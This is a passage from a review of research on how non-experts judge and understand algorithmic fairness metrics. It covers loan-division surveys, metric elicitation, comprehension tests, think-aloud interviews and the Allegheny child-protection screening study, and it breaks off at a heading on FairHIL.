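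Harrison and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to how each study displayed the models. Participants in the earlier study had to work out rates from ten coloured figures, while those in Harrison and colleagues' study read the rates off a labelled chart. The wording may also matter, because Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more "discriminatory", a word that suggests differences between groups. Harrison and colleagues asked about bias and fairness separately, and 39% of their participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but also as not very fair. One participant objected that mistakenly denying bail to 35% of both races was still a high error rate, a problem that metrics cannot detect if they only compare groups.

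Participants could also say whether they would rather have a human judge than a model. In eight of the 12 versions, a significant majority (58% to 81%) preferred the judge, and no version showed a significant preference for a model. People often explained that a judge can consider each case individually. A study that offers only models will still produce a preferred metric for someone who doesn't want a model at all.

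### Dividing a loan

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) asked people to judge loan decisions rather than models. In the scenario, two people each want to borrow $50,000, but the loan officer has only $50,000 to lend. Participants saw how likely each applicant was to repay and rated three decisions from 1 ("not fair at all") to 9 ("completely fair"): give all the money to the applicant more likely to repay, split it equally, or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates.

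The researchers used these decisions to test three definitions of fairness between individuals. The first requires that similar people get similar amounts, and the second that a worse applicant never get more than a better one. The third, "calibrated fairness", requires that people get money in proportion to their merit. This differs from the calibration of risk scores.

In the first study, 200 participants each saw one pair of applicants and had no information about race.

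| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Significant differences in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Proportional above equal, equal above all-to-one |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional above both others |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional and all-to-one above equal |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional above equal |

In a second study, 1,800 new participants learned that one applicant was Black and the other white. They again rated the proportional split highest overall. When the repayment rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, they rated giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate above an equal split only if that applicant was Black. Under all three definitions, race should not make that difference. Saxena and colleagues see this result as some support for affirmative action.

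The ratings don't establish the researchers' conclusion that people tend to favour calibrated fairness. Calibrated fairness permits only the proportional split, but the other two definitions can permit that split too. The researchers argue that someone who held the "never favour the worse applicant" rule would rate all three decisions about equally, since the rule permits them all. But a person can hold that rule as a minimum and still prefer some permitted decisions to others. The proportional split is also always the middle option, so it would appeal to anyone who likes a compromise. A lender's classifier approves or refuses people, so it has no equivalent of giving someone $18,182 out of $50,000.

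Research on dividing goods has the same difficulty. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people proposed how to divide goods that the recipients valued differently. In one case, equal numbers chose an equitable allocation, in which all recipients valued their own shares equally, and an envy-free one, in which nobody preferred someone else's share. The envy-free allocation was also efficient, meaning that no other allocation would have made someone better off without making anyone worse off. The people who chose it may therefore have cared about efficiency and not about envy.

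*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) describes an experiment in which 150 participants judged a pirate's share of some treasure. Some said whether the share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for another pirate's. A person can accept a share and still want to swap it, so the question asked can affect which definition of fairness seems to fit their answers.

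### Metric elicitation

Metric elicitation searches a continuous range of preferences instead of a short list. It starts by describing a preference as weights on different kinds of correct decision or error. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, assume in the simplest case that a person values a model according to

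a·TP + b·TN

where TP and TN are the shares of all applicants who are true positives and true negatives. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so a single angle θ can represent both, with a = cos θ and b = sin θ. At 0° the person cares only about approving good risks, and at 90° only about refusing bad ones.

Each angle has its own best lending rule. If an applicant will repay with probability p, approving them is worth a·p on average and refusing them is worth b·(1 − p). The lender should therefore approve anyone for whom p is at least b/(a + b).

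| Angle | a | b | Approve if the chance of repayment is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% (everyone) |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.38 | 29% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 67.5° | 0.38 | 0.92 | 71% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 100% (almost nobody) |

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that, as the angle increases, the value a person places on the corresponding model rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak is at the person's own angle, and the algorithm closes in on it:

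1. Take the models at the two ends of the range and at the three points that divide it into quarters.
2. Ask the person to compare each model with the next one along, which takes four comparisons.
3. Keep the half of the range that surrounds the preferred model.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint.

Suppose a borrower prefers the 29% rule both to approving everyone and to the 50% rule. The peak must then lie between 0° and 45°, so the next five models are at 0°, 11.25°, 22.5°, 33.75° and 45°. The range starts at 90° and halves each round, so narrowing it to less than one degree takes seven rounds, or 28 comparisons.

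But the last comparisons are between nearly identical models. When the range is 1.4° wide, neighbouring models are about a third of a degree apart. Near 30°, their cut-offs are roughly 36.6% and 36.9%, so they might make identical decisions about 200 applicants. The theory allows for wrong answers when two models are this close and puts a limit on the resulting error, but extra rounds then add little. The 2018 paper tested the algorithm only on simulated respondents, which followed a formula.

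*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to test metric elicitation on people. Ten participants, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, compared models for diagnosing cancer. For each model, a flow chart and a bar chart showed how many patients out of 100 fell into each category of right and wrong diagnosis. The program searched over cut-offs instead of angles and stopped after halving the search range five times, which took 20 comparisons.

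All ten participants gave more weight to detecting cancer than to clearing healthy patients, but the ratio varied widely. It was about 1.8 to 1 for one participant, 7 to 1 for three others and 31 to 1 for two more. Each participant then made 15 further comparisons between randomly chosen models. The inferred weights predicted between 73% and 100% of these choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten participants. These results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't compare them with those of a simpler method. Choices between some random pairs are easy to predict, and any rule that strongly favoured detecting cancer might have done nearly as well.

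In the interviews afterwards, everyone knew which mistake was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse. Participants found it easier to compare two models than to put a number on the difference, which is a better reason to use comparisons. Ali and colleagues also learned that people wanted to know more about how each mistake would affect a patient financially and emotionally.

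None of this yet concerns fairness between groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to a cost with two parts:

(1 − λ) × (weighted errors) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups' error rates)

The algorithm finds the weights in three stages. It starts with models that treat all groups alike, so the gaps are zero and the answers depend only on the weights on errors. Next, it fixes one group's rates at those of a trivial model, such as one that approves everyone, and varies the other group's rates to find the weights on the gaps. Finally, it searches for λ, the importance of fairness relative to accuracy.

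In simulations, the method recovered the weights closely and ranked real classifiers better than standard metrics did. But for two groups and yes-or-no decisions, it needs about 550 comparisons to reach the precision used in the simulations, by the paper's formula. Accepting lower precision would reduce that number, but participants would still have to judge some strange models, such as one that approves everyone in one group while assessing the other normally.

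The formula also rules out demographic parity, because it includes only gaps in error rates. The model in the loan example has no such gaps, so a person who objected to its unequal approval rates could not express that objection, however many questions they answered. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows more metrics by letting the penalty for unfairness depend on the square of the groups' rates, but this requires estimating even more weights.

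### Setting a threshold

Instead of making hundreds of comparisons, people can adjust the model themselves. *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, describes an interactive tool from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and engineering school. Participants set risk thresholds, the cut-offs at which a model's decision changes, and watch several fairness metrics trade off against each other. Unlike fairness thresholds, risk thresholds are part of the decision rule.

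In the loan example, someone choosing how far to lower the cut-off for group B would discover the conflict between demographic parity and the outcome test without seeing either formula.

The researchers want to know which Pareto-optimal settings people consider fair. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no change would improve one goal without harming another. They also ask whether the tool's design changes what people see as fair. The Mack Institute, a Wharton research centre, lists the project as a funded proposal and gives no results.

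Cut-offs make good controls because they often produce the best available trade-offs, but *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that whether they do depends on the fairness measure and on what people gain or lose from a decision. In some of its examples, most of the best trade-offs set a minimum score for one group and a maximum score for the other, so the second group's highest scorers lose out. A tool whose slider sets only minimum scores can't produce such a rule. Few people would mind, but a setting described as the best trade-off may only be the best of those the slider can reach.

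Fairness can also conflict with privacy. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants weighed fairness against other goals in scenarios about insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. Their preferences differed significantly between scenarios for only two trade-offs, both between fairness and protection from attacks that reveal something about a model's training data.

### Where inference breaks down

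Researchers can only infer a metric that they allowed for. Srivastava and colleagues could report that some participants matched no metric on the list, but the search over angles always produces an angle, even for someone whose view of fairness has nothing to do with weighing errors.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues had 43 participants pick out pairs of defendants whom a model should treat alike, rather than choose from a list of metrics. A program then looked for the most accurate model that respected those pairs. Some participants' pairs were so demanding that applying them strictly left the model no better than random guessing. The method also produces constraints on particular people, which a bank can't easily state as a policy or check for a new group of applicants.

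Several metrics may also fit the same answers. When base rates are equal, for example, a model can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity, so a preference for that model is consistent with either. Adaptive tests reduce this problem by selecting cases where the candidate metrics give different results, but they can't distinguish a candidate from a metric the test didn't include.

Inferring a metric from choices also loses the reasons behind them. A participant who objects to an algorithm that flags only Black women may distrust the recorded outcomes, think that equal treatment matters more than accuracy, or not have looked at the outcomes. In each case, they would appear to favour demographic parity, but only in the second do they clearly want a bank to adopt it. Srivastava and colleagues collected written explanations, in which one unmatched participant focused on false negatives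 in some tests and accuracy in others. The program used only the choices, so it couldn't distinguish a change of mind from carelessness.

Finally, the participants' answers have no consequences for them. Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, proposed an experiment to measure how much that matters. Online workers would vote on how to divide bonus payments. The vote would decide real payments for half of them and would be hypothetical for the other half. A difference between the two halves would suggest that people who only imagine being a defendant or a borrower may choose differently than they would if the decision affected them.

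## Explaining the metrics and checking that people understand them

Researchers can explain several metrics to people and ask which one they prefer, instead of inferring a metric from their choices. But researchers learn little from a preference for equalized odds if the person misunderstood the metric. Researchers have tried several ways of explaining metrics to people without training in AI, and a few have tested how well those people understood the explanations.

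### The FEE interface

For *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues built the Fairness Explainer and Explorer (FEE), an interactive program that explains eight metrics using a credit model and 200 loan applicants. Its 18 users could look up any applicant's features, ground-truth label and model prediction in a table.

Suppose a user wants to understand predictive equality for age. FEE first shows a definition in plain words and a chart with three bars: the rate for applicants under 25, the rate for those aged 25 and over, and the difference between the two. If that isn't enough, the user can click through to the applicants themselves. Each appears as a small picture, green for good credit and red for bad. The program sorts the pictures into boxes by age group, real outcome and prediction, and gives each box a title, a colour and a count. Below them is the formula, with the boxes in place of symbols.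 With the numbers from the loan example, it would read:

Group A: 4 approved ÷ (4 approved + 36 refused) = 10%

Group B: 7 approved ÷ (7 approved + 63 refused) = 10%

All 110 people in these boxes are bad risks. For equal opportunity, the user would see the 90 good risks instead. The boxes therefore show who is left out of each metric, which is hard to see from a percentage. Luo and colleagues report that some participants rejected equal opportunity because it covers only applicants with good credit.

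Individual fairness metrics are explained with different visuals. For consistency, the user picks an applicant and sees the five nearest neighbours with the model's decision on each. For counterfactual fairness, a pie chart shows how many decisions stay the same when the feature changes, and the user can open the cases where the decision changes. Users can also alter labels or predictions and watch the group metrics change, which eight of the 18 praised.

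Eight participants found FEE mentally demanding, and one needed about half of the hour-long session to understand it. Six wanted to know what the metrics meant in practice. One of them said, "I can understand how they are calculated but don't know what the point is."

For *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues extended FEE with a description of each metric's strengths and limitations. They also made 0% mean perfect fairness for every metric. In FEE, perfect fairness was 0% for group metrics and 100% for individual ones, which was likely to confuse people.

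Luo and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the metrics in *EARN Fairness*, and some participants' reasons don't match the metrics they chose. One participant favoured predictive equality, saying that lenders should take care not to lend to people with bad credit. But this person seems to have wanted such mistakes to be rare, whereas the metric only requires them to be equally common in each group.

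### Testing comprehension

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) presents each metric as a rule that a human decision maker, such as a manager sending out job offers, has to follow. The explanations leave out AI.

The first survey had 147 participants, recruited to roughly match the US population in ethnicity and education. Each read about demographic parity applied to job offers, employee awards or lollipops for school art projects, then answered nine questions. One question was how many women must get job offers if 100 men and 200 women apply and 10 men get offers. (The answer is 20.) Another was whether the rule always allows the manager to make offers only to the best-qualified applicants. It doesn't, because women's share of the best-qualified applicants may differ from their share of all applicants.

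The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Guessing would average 4, since two questions had four options and seven had two. Participants who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1. Those who had used only their own ideas of fairness averaged 4.9, and those who had combined their own ideas with the rule averaged 4.7, both not much better than guessing. These two groups were also worse at explaining the rule and less likely to criticise it, so Saha and colleagues conclude that these participants had failed to understand the rule rather than rejected it.

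In the second survey, 349 people each read one of four rules about hiring, this time with pictures of the applicants. Only half said they had applied the rule and nothing else. The table shows how comprehension varied between the rules.

| Rule | Questions kept | Score compared with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 7 of 9 | – |
| Predictive equality | 7 of 9 | 5 points lower (not significant) |
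| Equalized odds | 8 of 9 | 8 points lower (not significant after correction) |
| Equal opportunity, as equal false negative rates | 4 of 9 | 11 points lower (significant) |

The poor result for equal opportunity may be due to the wording. The survey described the rule in terms of qualified applicants who did not get offers, and several participants wrote that they couldn't see why a company would turn qualified people down. Because equal false negative rates are equivalent to equal true positive rates, the rule could also have said that qualified men and qualified women should have the same chance of an offer. Participants might have found that easier to understand, and it is closer to the explanation in FEE. Saha and colleagues did not compare the two wordings.

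The test also worked less well for this rule. For each rule, the researchers dropped questions whose answers correlated weakly with the rest of a participant's score. This left four questions for equal opportunity, on which guessing would average about 38%, and seven for demographic parity, on which it would average about 43%. The choice of questions may therefore explain part of the 11-point gap. Across all four rules, participants averaged 53%, compared with about 42% for guessing.

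People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Most participants in both surveys were confident that they could apply the rule. More confident participants scored higher in the first survey, but confidence was unrelated to scores in the second. A better check was to hide the rule and ask people to explain it in their own words. Those who explained it correctly averaged 83% on the other questions, while every other group averaged below 60%.

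Participants who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity had an average comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The second survey found the same tendency across the four rules, but the correlation was very weak (−0.11), with comprehension explaining only about 1% of the variation in how much people liked a rule. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a metric may also see what it sacrifices, and they worry that those who understand least may be the least likely to protest. Another possible explanation is that people who rush through a survey tend to tick "agree" and get the questions wrong. Either way, a poll that doesn't check comprehension may count some approval that people would withdraw if they understood the metric.

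### The four-country survey

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) explained four metrics to 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. They used plain names, such as "Equal Ratio" for demographic parity and "Equal Number" for selecting the same number of people from each group, however many apply. Each explanation had a short definition and a table with examples of a fair and an unfair selection. For equal opportunity, the fair selection takes 10 of the 20 qualified people in one group and 20 of the 40 in the other, while the unfair one takes all 20 in the first group and 20 of the 40 in the second. These tables serve much the same purpose as FEE's boxes, but they use round numbers and give people no real cases to explore.

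Two multiple-choice questions followed each explanation. The researchers analysed only the participants who answered at least four of the eight questions correctly: 512 in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. These 1,533 people were 38% of all participants.

The questionnaire may have caused some of the failures. In the published English version, the definition of Equal Ratio is a copy of the one for Equal Number, including its example of selecting 100 men and 100 women. The worked table underneath is correct, with 15 of 35 people selected from one group and 30 of 70 from the other. Participants then had to say which selection would be fair if one group had 100 candidates and the other had 50. The correct answer is 20 and 10, but 20 and 20 is also an option, and anyone who trusted the definition would choose it. The second question on Equal Ratio has the same problem.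 A later question, on equalized odds, refers to "unqualified persons" selected from among the qualified, which makes no sense.

Sasaki and colleagues published the questionnaire only in English, so it is unclear whether the Chinese, French and Japanese versions had the same errors, or whether they introduced the mistaken definition while preparing the paper. If American participants saw that definition, those who read it carefully could have lost two of their eight marks.

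Participants could also pass the check by luck, since someone who guessed every answer would have an 11% chance of getting four or more right. If all 759 French participants who failed were guessing, nearly 100 of the 241 who passed were probably guessing too. The researchers mention random answering as one possible reason French participants so often chose Equal Number, the first option on the list.

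Passing the check also doesn't show that someone understood the metric they later chose. A participant could get all four questions on Equal Number and Equal Ratio right, get the other four wrong, and then choose equalized odds. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have distinguished equalized odds from equal opportunity. They cite Saha and colleagues for the finding that non-experts struggle with equalized odds, but equal opportunity was the only metric that scored significantly lower in that study.

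### How the form of display changes the answer

Two accurate explanations can lead people to different judgements. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, recruited 80 Americans online and asked them which features an algorithm should use to predict reoffending or loan repayment. Some saw the data as a written summary and others as a scatterplot, which shows each person as a dot. Half of each group also saw the real outcomes. The question concerned procedural fairness, so the results may not carry over to metrics.

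Overall, participants were more willing to include a feature when they read about it in text, but the effect depended on the kind of feature. In the researchers' model of the loan scenario, text roughly doubled the odds that participants would accept the loan amount as a feature but more than halved the odds that they would accept age. Showing participants the real outcomes made them less willing to include features for predicting reoffending but made no difference for loans. Each condition had only about 20 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

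The scatterplot with real outcomes gave participants the most information, but it was the only display that left them doubtful about their decisions. Some said they couldn't read the graphs. Participants who did better on a short test of reading graphs gave lower fairness ratings, as did those with more education. Similarly, Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a rule better liked it slightly less.

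If changing text to dots can alter what people accept, a written list of a metric's strengths and limitations, like the one Luo and colleagues added to FEE, probably can too. Participants had asked for this kind of help. But whoever writes the list decides which drawbacks to mention, and that may influence which metric people choose. A researcher could test this by varying the list between participants.

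Webb, Davoust and colleagues, in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, concentrated on practical consequences. In this Oxford-led study, participants compared five algorithms for allocating 48 places on optional courses to 48 students, who had rated each course from 1 to 7. One algorithm maximises the sum of students' ratings for the courses they get, and another maximises the lowest of those ratings. For example, the first would give three students courses they rated 7, 7 and 2 rather than courses they rated 5, 5 and 4, while the second would do the opposite. The other three favour students with good grades to varying degrees. Each algorithm's description came with a chart showing how likely students were to get a course they had rated 1, 2 and so on up to 7.

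The researchers collected 106 responses through a questionnaire and focus groups, and fewer than five comments suggested a misunderstanding. Participants' choices also changed with the context in a way that made sense. Many gave more weight to grades when the places were in medical specialisms instead of optional courses.

This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a test. The participants were postgraduates and working professionals, and only about a fifth had a non-technical background. Webb and colleagues treated using the same vocabulary as the descriptions as one sign of understanding, but people could do that by copying. Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the rule before asking people to explain it.

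### Whom the checks leave out

Excluding people who fail a comprehension check makes the remaining answers easier to interpret. Suppose 240 out of 1,000 participants understand the metrics and 40% of them choose equal opportunity, while the other 760 choose at random from five options. Equal opportunity then gets about 25% of all votes, but 40% of the votes from people who understand the metrics. The 40% figure better reflects what people think once they understand the choice.

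But the other 760 will still apply for loans, and nobody has found out what they would consider fair. They are also unlikely to be a random selection. In the second survey by Saha and colleagues, people with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. A pass mark would therefore exclude a larger share of less educated people, whom the researchers expect biased systems to harm most.

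Exclusion also complicates comparisons between countries. Sasaki and colleagues recruited samples that matched each country's population by age and gender, but kept half of the Chinese participants and a quarter of the French. Japanese participants passed at twice the French rate, although 27% of the Japanese sample had a degree compared with 42% of the French, so education alone can't explain the differences. Translation or effort may have played a part.

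The number of people a comprehension check excludes depends on the pass mark the researcher sets. Van Berkel and colleagues asked two questions about the background information and excluded the five participants who got both wrong. Requiring two correct answers would have excluded 22 of the 80 participants.

Whether researchers should exclude people who fail a comprehension test depends on why they are consulting them. If they want evidence about which metric suits a system, a choice based on a misunderstanding adds little, although the person may still have useful things to say about harms. If they are asking because the people affected have a right to decide, excluding someone for failing a test is much harder to defend, for the same reasons that democracies don't make voters pass exams.

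Researchers can at least publish the results with and without the people who failed, which would show whether excluding them changes the findings. They can also treat a high failure rate as a fault in the explanation. Saha and colleagues told participants that the survey measured the quality of the description, not their ability, and rewrote parts of their first survey after piloting it in person with nine people. In those interviews, they noticed that some people were answering from their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule. An interviewer can correct this mistake before the person makes a choice, but interviews reach far fewer people than an online survey.

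## Think-aloud interviews with an interactive tool

In a think-aloud session, a participant works through a task while saying whatever comes to mind. In fairness studies that use this method, people explore a model's decisions with an interactive tool. The researcher can hear them misread a metric or change their minds about one, whereas a survey records only their final answer.

### How a session works

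Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, set out the rules for think-aloud studies in the 1980s. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) recommend warm-up tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head, to get participants used to talking. A participant might mutter "carry the 2" and then "seven twenty". Such fragments are a good sign, because people who speak in tidy sentences are probably explaining themselves to the researcher, which Ericsson and Simon want to avoid.

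They distinguish three levels of speech. At level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words, and at level 2 they put other thoughts, such as images, into words. Level 3 covers descriptions and explanations, which take extra thinking that the task doesn't require. Questions from the researcher tend to produce level 3 speech, so under the strict rules the researcher may only remind a silent participant to "keep talking". According to *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, practice in software testing has since moved far from these rules, and an interactive form of the method has developed alongside the original.

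After the session, researchers transcribe the recording, divide it into segments and label each segment with a code. They group the codes into themes. For example, one participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues said that a child too young to talk is at higher risk of abuse, and the researchers grouped this comment under the theme that an algorithm should know about important predictors. Another researcher might have grouped it under the vulnerability of small children, so it helps if two people code the same transcript and compare results.

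Coding the recordings is also slow. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people solving arithmetic puzzles. Two of the researchers each needed about eight hours to code 50 recordings. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. A language model coded them all in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the two researchers less than they agreed with each other. Arithmetic has clear steps, and someone's reasons for calling a decision unfair may be harder for a model to code.

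### Whether speaking changes the thinking

People who only voice their thoughts seem to think much as they would in silence. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, cite a meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues of 94 studies, which found that thinking aloud did not change performance unless people were also asked to explain their thinking, which improved it. There are exceptions, such as an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on a test of abstract reasoning, for unknown reasons.

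Wurgaft and colleagues compared participants who thought aloud with 60 people who solved puzzles silently. On the same puzzles, the think-aloud group took about seven seconds longer and solved 49%, against 53% for the silent group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups found the same puzzles hard.

These experiments mostly use tasks with right answers, and preferences may be easier to disturb. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters. Fairness has no comparable expert standard, so a researcher can't tell whether giving reasons has improved or worsened someone's judgement. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that attitudes people form this way might be better informed, but argue that the change can also do harm.

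Think-aloud interviews also miss some of what participants think. People can report only the thoughts they notice, and *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* warns that they may adjust what they say to please the researcher. For example, a participant who thinks banks are right to distrust foreign borrowers may not say so.

Even so, what people say can help to separate rules that fit their choices equally well. Such rules are the main difficulty in inferring a metric from choices alone. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find the formula that best predicted each of 72 people's choices between gambles. When the program also had transcripts of their thinking, its predictions improved for 60% of them, and for 69% the best formula belonged to a different family. Some of those changes in family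 may be due to chance, because Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches of the same choices would give different families.

### The child-protection study

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to fairness metrics, using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as their case. Since August 2016, the tool has given staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score for reports of child abuse or neglect. Staff consider the score when deciding whether the county should investigate a report. The researchers used synthetic data modelled on the county's records and reduced the score to two classes, high risk and low risk. A false positive can send an investigator to a family whose child is safe, and a false negative can leave a child in danger.

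The 12 participants were four parents and eight people recruited as social workers. All eight were enrolled in social work programmes, and three of them had no experience of the job. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so the study leaves out the people the tool affects most. Each participant spent about 90 minutes on a video call, sharing their screen and thinking aloud.

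The interview had four steps:

1. Participants compared 14 pairs of cases without seeing the algorithm's predictions. They could give both cases the same priority, put one first, or decline to judge. The early pairs differed in a single feature and later ones in two or more. The researchers also asked whether a fair algorithm should meet each of three criteria: unawareness, demographic parity and equalized odds.
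2. Participants saw random pairs with the predictions and pointed out any that seemed unfair.
3. They chose a reference case, and the tool plotted every other case by its similarity to that one. Sliders set how much each feature counted.
4. They divided the cases into groups and saw how the algorithm performed on each.

In the third step, the tool measures how far apart two cases p and q are with a weighted distance:

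distance = √( Σᵢ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² )

Here wᵢ is the weight the participant gives to feature i. Suppose one case differs from the reference only in the child's age, by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another differs only in the number of earlier reports, by 0.4. With weights of 1, the second case is closer to the reference. If the participant raises the weight on earlier reports to 4, the second case's distance becomes 0.8 and the first case is closer. If the participant sets the weight on race to zero, two cases that differ only in race count as identical. By choosing the weights, the participant supplies the measure of similarity that individual fairness needs.

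To save time, Cheng and colleagues moved the questions about group criteria from the last step to the first. Participants saw pictures explaining demographic parity and equalized odds, but they answered before seeing how the algorithm treated any group.

### What participants supported

The researchers asked about each criterion for five features, which gives 60 answers per criterion. The table shows how many answers favoured it.

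| Feature | Unawareness | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Child's gender | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Family's race | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Perpetrator's gender and use of public assistance, combined | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| All answers | 41.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

Participants didn't have to choose between the criteria, and many accepted more than one. For the child's gender, eight of the 12 participants supported equalized odds and seven supported demographic parity, so at least three supported both, although the two conflict when base rates differ. Each participant also gave the same answer about equalized odds for all five features, so its lead reflects eight people in favor and four against, not 60 independent opinions.

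Participants' comments show that they understood the question differently, which makes the percentages harder to trust. Some took it to mean whether meeting a criterion would be enough to make an algorithm fair, others whether an algorithm had to meet it, and others whether someone should force the algorithm to meet it. One person rejected equalized odds because it might mean lowering accuracy for some group. Another also opposed lowering accuracy but supported equalized odds for every feature, so the two were counted on opposite sides even though they agreed on the substance. A survey would not have shown this, which is a strong argument for listening to people as they answer.

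### The reasons they gave

Most participants wanted the algorithm to know a child's age, because young children can't tell anyone what is happening to them. Participants disagreed about whether it should use race. One parent feared that using race could lead to systemic racism, but would let the algorithm record it to report disparities, which is the distinction between using a feature and testing for it. A social worker wanted the algorithm to put people of colour first, saying they are the ones who need help.

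This last view treats a high-risk prediction as a benefit, while people who object to the large share of Black children in foster care see it as a burden. Demographic parity doesn't specify which it is, so two people can both call a gap in high-risk predictions unfair but disagree about which group it hurts.

The main objection to demographic parity was that actual risk differs between groups, especially by age. One participant added that fewer adults watch children under five than schoolchildren, so older children may be reported more often without suffering more abuse. This criticism applies to the data as well as the metric. Another participant wanted high-risk predictions to match the demographic data on victims, which Cheng and colleagues warn could reinforce past injustice.

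Supporters of equalized odds mostly said they wanted accuracy to be high and equal for everyone. Equalized odds requires the rates of missed cases and false alarms to each be equal across groups. An algorithm could be 90% accurate for both boys and girls but have a higher rate of missed cases for girls and a higher rate of false alarms for boys. Some participants also wanted higher accuracy for larger groups or for those most at risk, which goes against the criterion. Support for equalized odds may show that people care about errors, but not that they want error rates to be exactly equal.

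### Comparing pairs of cases

Cheng and colleagues report little agreement on individual cases, but the level of agreement depends on how many participants must give the same answer. All 12 agreed on only one of the 14 pairs, where they put the more serious allegation first. At least ten agreed on five pairs, and a majority agreed on 11. Where two cases differed only in the child's age, six participants put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority. On the most divided pair, which differed in the child's age and gender and in the number of parents, four participants wanted equal priority, five chose one case and three chose the other.

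Participants struggled when many features differed at once. One said it would be easier if only one thing changed. Some made up stories to fill in what the records left out. Others counted points for each side, which can give a minor feature as much influence as a serious allegation. The real data has more than 100 features, and the researchers left some out to keep the task manageable. They did not measure mental effort, so the evidence of overload comes only from what participants said.

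Participants also used "unfair" to mean "wrong". One called a low-risk prediction unfair because the child had a single parent who was accused of substance abuse, and didn't compare the case with any other. A developer can't tell from such a complaint which cases the algorithm should have treated alike.

### What consistency means

According to Cheng and colleagues, participants held consistent beliefs across protected features, giving the same answer for 4.4 of the five features on average. But with yes-or-no questions, at least three of five answers must match, and answering by coin toss would give an average of 3.4. Equalized odds also raises the average, because every participant gave the same answer for all five features. For the other two criteria, the average is about 4.1.

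In the table, support for demographic parity falls from seven for the child's gender to three for age, so at least four of the 12 participants answered differently for those two features. At least four also changed their answers on unawareness, which had six supporters for race and two for age. Luo and colleagues later summarised the finding as "a consistent metric preference across various protected features", in contrast to their own credit-rating study, where most people switched metrics between features. That summary is too strong, partly because Cheng and colleagues never asked participants to choose between metrics.

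People can give different answers for different features and still hold consistent beliefs. Someone who thinks an algorithm should use whatever predicts risk may allow it to use age but not gender if they believe that only age predicts it. Someone else might say yes five times because the questions sound alike. Researchers need to know people's reasons to tell these cases apart. Cheng and colleagues report some reasons. For example, one participant rejected equalized odds for every feature and explained that the objection was the same whichever group was involved.

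Cheng and colleagues also found that people's answers about groups were consistent with their answers about individuals. For instance, one participant prioritized a younger child and later rejected demographic parity by age, citing that earlier choice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people arrived with fairness beliefs already formed. But the interview asked about the pair first, so the participant may have worked out the general view from that choice during the interview. The interview was also not a pure think-aloud session by Ericsson and Simon's standards, because the researchers asked people to explain their choices. Asking for explanations suits a study of considered opinions, but makes it hard to know what people thought beforehand.

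Participants' answers did not always fit together. At least ten wanted equal priority for two cases that differed only in race, while half wanted the algorithm to know the family's race, so at least four must have held both views. These views are compatible if those participants wanted the algorithm to use race when weighing other information, such as a history of reports from biased neighbours. The researchers interviewed each person once, so they can't say whether anyone would have given the same answers a month later.

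### FairHIL and its users' requirements

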